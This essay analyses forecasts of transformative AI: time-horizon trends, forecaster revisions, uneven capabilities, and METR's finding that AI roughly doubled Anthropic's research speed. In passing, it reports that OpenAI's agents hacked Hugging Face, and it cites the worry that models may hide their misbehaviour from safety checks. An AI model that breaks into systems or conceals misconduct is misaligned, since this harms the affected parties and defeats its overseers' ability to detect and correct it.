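Optimistic extrapolations can also fail quickly. In July, after revenue had been rising steeply, Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. In the third quarter they were earning at an annual rate of about $108 billion, and OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stopped growing. Wiblin also saw little sign of the coming breakthroughs in mathematics. He noted in the same review that a renaissance in AI mathematics, which he had once thought might be close, had not happened yet. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than five months later.

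### Did revisions after disappointments help?

Nobody knows yet whether the later dates that forecasters gave in 2025 were more accurate than the ones they replaced. Metaculus users, for example, moved in the right direction that year if AGI arrives in 2035, but not if it arrives in 2028. For now, we can check only predictions about intermediate steps.

Greenblatt's revised forecast of the pace was too low. If time horizons had doubled every 170 days, as he forecast, they would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 15 hours by 20 November 2026. METR's longest measurement for a public model at that date was 27 hours. The 135-day doubling time that he had calculated for the part of 2025 before his revision would have given about 25 hours, but he had suspected that the faster rate was a one-time bump caused by o3. His original hope of eight hours by August 2025 had been too high,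 since models passed that level only around February 2026.

Cotra revised her forecast in the other direction after an impressive release, and may have made it worse. Her January prediction of 24 hours looks very close to METR's 27, while her March guess of over 100 looks much too high. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR had introduced harder tasks by November and Cotra had been guessing about tasks like the old ones. The year also had almost six weeks left.

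Cotra blamed her January forecast on a rule of thumb that time horizons double twice a year, which was the average rate since 2019. Using only the 2025 trend, she would have predicted 54 hours, and she concluded that she should have given more weight to the latest year. Doing so would have helped Greenblatt in August 2025, but it would have led Cotra to predict twice what METR had measured by November. This is partly because the two forecasts started from different models. GPT-5 was only a modest advance on o3, whereas Opus 4.5 was a large jump, and progress tends to look slower when measured from a jump.

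These two cases are only weak evidence that forecasters give too much weight to the latest release, whether it disappoints or impresses them, because both involve the same measurement of mostly software tasks. Some forecasts also can't be judged from a single result. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If this doesn't happen, 10% may still have been the right number. Checking her accuracy would take many such forecasts, to see whether events she considers 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

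The forecasts aren't independent evidence either. The forecasters read one another's work, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how fast uplift was growing partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. Nearly all of them also watch METR's measurements, so when they all move their dates in the same direction, they may be reacting to a new result from that one organization.

### Weaknesses of the record

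*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) is an audit of public evidence on 62 AI systems. Of the 71 measurements it collected, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon project. Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the measurements and adding the squares, which gave 0.542. Dividing 1 by this gives the equivalent of 1.85 equal sources, so the evidence was slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it.

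Many forecasts also assume a relationship between ability and the computing power used in training. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a METR time horizon. Companies had kept the amount of computing power secret for most of the closed models, including every one from 2026, and METR had measured none of the models that anyone can download.

Changing a test can also change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven models' results on the original version of METR's test and its January 2026 revision, and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a range of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become a little under six months on the new one. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the comparison includes only seven models.

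Costa chose the systems by hand and used only public information, so the percentages may not hold for all AI models. The audit also covers only the data behind forecasts, not how accurate the forecasts were. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how reliable the field is.

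Differences in definition also make the record harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which may sound like nearly the same event, was 2116, 69 years later. The AI Futures Project changed its definition in August 2026. It had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development, and it now forecasts when milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by regulation would therefore not count against its newest dates.

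Costa recommends that forecasters set their scoring rules in advance, including what happens if someone revises the test. Cotra's prediction of 24 hours shows why, because it is now hard to tell how close she came.

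## What uneven capability implies for the arrival of transformative AI

People can agree on how uneven models are and still expect transformative AI at very different times. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often disagree about timelines. Much of the disagreement comes from four inferences from this unevenness. Some people conclude that transformative AI will arrive only when the slowest-developing ability it needs does. Some think forecasters should ignore swings of opinion and extrapolate the trend. Others expect sudden change once the last bottleneck is removed, and still others think AI can transform or endanger society while it is still uneven. A person can hold several of these views at once.

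### The slowest necessary ability sets the date

The first inference assumes that the work requires several abilities, and that neither people nor a model's stronger abilities can make up for its weakest one. If so, a forecast based on scores for the strong abilities will put the arrival of transformative AI too early.

A worked example shows how large the error could be. Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so at that rate the horizon would reach a month in

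3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 9.5 months

or early September 2027. Now suppose a job also needs an ability at which models lag, such as noticing that a project has the wrong goal. Let its horizon be one hour, doubling every seven months. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured a time horizon for such an ability. It would reach a month in 7 × log₂(167) ≈ 52 months, or more than four years. The table adds some variations.

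| Ability | Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, at 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| Coding, at 80% success | About 5.4 hours | 3.6 months | May 2028 |
| Invented lagging ability | 1 hour | 3.6 months | February 2029 |
| Invented lagging ability | 1 hour | 7 months | March 2031 |
| Invented lagging ability | 1 hour | 12 months | April 2034 |

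If the lagging ability doubles every seven months, AI could not do a job that needs both abilities until March 2031. Doubling the pace of the lagging ability would bring that date forward by more than two years, while faster progress in coding would not change it. By 2031 the coding horizon would have grown to about 280 years of human work, if the trend could last that long.

Even a month-long horizon would not let a firm do without its staff. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

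The trials of whole jobs support this inference, since agents that write excellent code still neglect strategy when they run a shop. But people are bad at identifying which ability is necessary. Before Claude Opus 4.5 became popular with programmers, many in the industry thought agents would remain unreliable until models could learn on the job or had some other major new design. Wiblin saw no such advance, and thought more training had made errors at each step rare enough that delegating became quicker than doing the work. Someone who expected useful coding agents only after continual learning would have predicted them too late.

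### Opinion is noise, so extrapolate the trend

Extrapolating the trend assumes that progress will continue at its measured pace and that the measurements reflect the abilities that matter. The best support for extrapolating is that people have repeatedly predicted since 2022 that AI was about to stop improving, and it never did. Even GPT-5, which disappointed the public, was on the existing trend.

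But the trend has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so a forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend would have expected only about half the progress that followed. Progress could also slow. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI companies will be buying such a large share of the world's chips that they can no longer expand their computing power as quickly by taking chips from other uses.

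Short trends are especially dangerous to extrapolate. By early July 2026, Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that growth had continued, the company's revenue would have equaled the world's economic output in early 2028. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47%, a rate that would multiply it by less than five in a year.

The assumption that the measurements reflect the right abilities is harder to defend. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much as its measurements suggest. Toner criticizes a well-known chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single line can't represent a model with such uneven abilities. Extrapolation therefore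 works best for predicting when models will do more of what the tests contain.

### Sudden change when the last bottleneck goes

If one missing ability keeps AI from doing a whole job, improving that ability can make all its other abilities useful for the job at once. Employment and productivity may therefore change little in the months beforehand. This pattern follows from the weak-link formulas, and coding agents are the clearest example, since opinion of them reversed within about two months.

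The public may also learn of such a change late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's faster pace since Claude Mythos becomes clear only when its unreleased models are counted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

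But jobs do not all have the same last bottleneck. Suppose 100 occupations each change overnight, on dates spread randomly over ten years. The change would be sudden for the workers affected, but the economy as a whole would lose or transform about ten occupations a year. Change would be sudden everywhere only if the same missing ability were the last bottleneck for many jobs, which is one reason continual learning gets so much attention.

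A change that surprises the public may already have been visible in measurements. METR's time horizons were rising for years before programmers changed their minds about agents. Choosing warning signs in advance, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, is useful only if somebody is measuring the ability that turns out to matter. They think long timelines would need revision if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. On METR's trend, the 50% horizon would pass two working weeks around May 2027.

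### Transformation without matching people

During the industrial revolution, steam engines could do very few of the things a labourer did, but they did them on a scale that changed where people lived and worked. Toner thinks AI could similarly be disruptive while people still cover for its weaknesses. New firms may gain the most from combining AI with human workers because they have fewer old procedures to change, and their success would change who has power over what happens next.

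Uneven AI could transform the economy, but the economic argument gives little reason to expect this soon. People still have to do the parts of the work that AI can't, and these weak links limit the overall gains. National productivity figures also do not yet show a transformation.

The case for danger is stronger, because an attacker may need only one success and can use people for any step the AI can't do. After Wiblin recorded his July review, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This did not require them to be good at unrelated tasks, such as running a café. Some harmful projects are also held back by hard steps, such as difficult laboratory work, and defenders can use AI too. Society's safety therefore depends partly on whether harmful abilities arrive before defenses against them.

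*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) explains why defence might lag. Researchers can make models more capable by optimising for a score, but safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. Faster research could therefore improve abilities more than safeguards. Governments also need time to understand a technology and respond to it, and faster AI research does not make legislatures work faster. Toner concludes that anyone who hopes to use AI for defence should develop those uses now instead of waiting for general progress to supply them.

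### Automated AI research

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, it might remove all its weak points together. This is the main argument against expecting a lagging ability to delay transformative AI for years. A company with a model that can do research could run many copies of it around the clock and assign them to improve whatever the model still does badly.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. By March 2026, AI had made its clearest gains in writing code for experiments. In one early study of choosing ideas, AI predicted which of two proposals would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. There was little evidence on how well AI could supervise a large training run, where engineers have to notice problems and intervene while the run continues.

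Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much this sped up research. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time coding. Even instant coding could then at most double the useful code, because the other work would take up all their time. The eightfold increase suggests that researchers can substitute extra code for other work. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

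This assumes that the new code is as valuable and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion, and a commenter on Kwa's note raised the possibility that teams test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude Mythos could choose research directions. Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of hand-picked cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin points out that it is easier to beat people on cases picked for their mistakes, and that AI models judged which direction was better.

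### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

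*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the assessors worked from the company's records and did not try the unreleased models themselves. They dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it, then compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
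| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimate for their own work | About 12 times |

The overall judgement concerns well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tailor its training to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding.

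METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but did not apply that guess to late 2025, when it thought other factors had probably mattered. AI contributed mostly by helping people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

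Readers can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work, and that one METR team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

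Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In an August report, it said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

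METR's estimate is the best available, but the public evidence for it is weaker than "twice as fast" suggests. That evidence covers one company over one year and comes mostly from benchmarks on which the newest models already score close to the maximum. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but warns that it may not apply to more complex real-world work.

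### From a twofold speed-up to a feedback loop

Employees may feel twelve times as productive while their company progresses only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a small overall speed-up may require a large speed-up in human work.

Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total to four without faster growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. The factor depends on how much of the original progress came from each source, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.

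Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of finding algorithms = √(labour × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, research needs four to nine times as much labour to go two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day.

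Cotra notes how well this matches the employees' figure of twelve, but the match is weak confirmation. Employees gave their estimates by emoji vote in informal Slack polls, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for a third of the result instead of half, going two to three times as fast would take 8 to 27 times as much labour.

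In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely than before that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. But he regards METR's report as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

The difference depends on a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Suppose each round of improvement leads to another 0.7 times as large. A first gain of 10 points then leads to gains of 7, 4.9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 33. If each round is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something outside the loop stops them.

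Davidson thinks the evidence has strengthened all three stages, but unequally:

- **From better models to more labour.** A moderate improvement in models recently brought a large increase in useful labour, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labour to total effort.** Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power. This counts against theories in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, but a shortage could still slow progress later.
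- **From effort to better models.** Part of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier than expected, such as those from reinforcement learning. This stage therefore seems slightly stronger.

Davidson adds that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should put more weight on the last stage, since something must have made progress faster. But the cause could have been a one-time gain, such as one from Anthropic's possibly late start on reasoning models, which would not strengthen the loop.

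### Computing power, harder problems and uneven research

Sceptics of a runaway loop point to limited computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a company that automated all its staff would have far more ideas than it could test. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos that the company considers computing power a much more important input than staff. He thinks replacing every employee with AI might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by ten or twenty.

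METR's finding somewhat limits this argument. In the substitution formula from economics, if labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the research effort. That would leave little room for the speed-up in algorithms that Cotra calculated. With an elasticity closer to 1, however, a shortage of computing power would slow progress gradually, and a twofold speed-up would be little evidence of how much more was possible. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions include the analysis behind that conclusion.

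Research problems also become harder. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet over the decade, this gain in productivity did little more than keep progress steady. Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands, also without a radical speed-up. Davidson accepts that the loop may not accelerate, but expects that full automation would still make progress two to three times as fast.

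Toner's reply is that automated research may itself be uneven. Unlike the other two, this reply would apply even if computing power were unlimited. An AI researcher needs to be able to tell whether a new model is better, so research on abilities such as business strategy would suffer from the same slow feedback that made models bad at them. Automated researchers might find a general method that improves every ability, as pretraining did, but they would have trouble confirming that it had worked.

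Suppose AI research can be automated in September 2027, when the coding horizon reaches a month. The invented lagging ability from the worked example would by then have a horizon of about two and a half hours.

| Effect of automated research on the lagging ability | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| None | March 2031 |
| Improves twice as fast | June 2029 |
| Improves three times as fast | November 2028 |

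The date would also be March 2031 if automating AI research required the lagging ability itself, because the speed-up could not begin until that ability arrived. Wiblin lists among the largest unknowns whether automated research needs the insight of the very best scientists, or whether huge numbers of fast but mediocre researchers would be enough.

### Will AI always look close to transformative?

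A more sceptical view, which circulated among AI researchers and their critics in early 2025, is that the lagging abilities are not improving at all. On this view, developers improve whatever they can test. As soon as someone builds a benchmark for a missing ability, companies train models to do well on it and the score rises, but the models remain as unhelpful as before at everything the benchmark left out. AI would therefore always seem about to transform the economy but never do so.

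This view explains why models can surpass experts on tests and then disappoint them at work. But it can also be used to explain away any evidence. Someone who holds it can attribute a higher score to training for the test, and can say a useful product only shows that its task was testable after all. The view is worth holding only if it rules out some possible outcomes.

The clearest candidate for evidence against the sceptical view is AI agents replacing a substantial share of experienced workers in a skilled occupation, such as software engineers past their first job. A firm that does this has judged AI on the whole job rather than on a sample of tasks. One clear case would count heavily against the sceptical view, while evidence for it could accumulate only slowly, with each year that passed without such a replacement.

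That has not visibly happened in 2026. Agents write most of Anthropic's code, but the American study of workers in jobs exposed to AI found an employment gap among the youngest and no widespread displacement. Anthropic's acceleration isn't conclusive either, because METR measured it largely with benchmarks. AI that is good at testable tasks could speed up the development of AI that is even better at them, without much effect on anything else.

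Other results from 2026 show improvement elsewhere too. Models went from designing useless tests of AI ability to designing some that METR considered borderline acceptable, and the agents in the AI Village stopped needing people to help them when they got confused. Businesses and programmers now pay for AI at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, which would be hard to explain if AI did well only on tests. Much of that money is for coding, though, where success is easy to check.

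A more moderate version of the sceptical view could still be right, in which training on checkable tasks helps only a little with other work. Wiblin says that, as far as he can tell, outsiders still know very little about how large this benefit is. The slower growth that Naam found in the tasks OpenAI's own staff gave to models is some evidence that it is small.

Companies could provide a better test from their own records. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much they spend on computing compared with staff. If the moderate sceptics are right, researchers will spend less time writing code and more time choosing ideas and judging results, and a company that cut its research staff would make slower progress. If the benefits of training spread widely, AI will also choose the ideas and judge the results,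 and companies will be able to do without most of their researchers.
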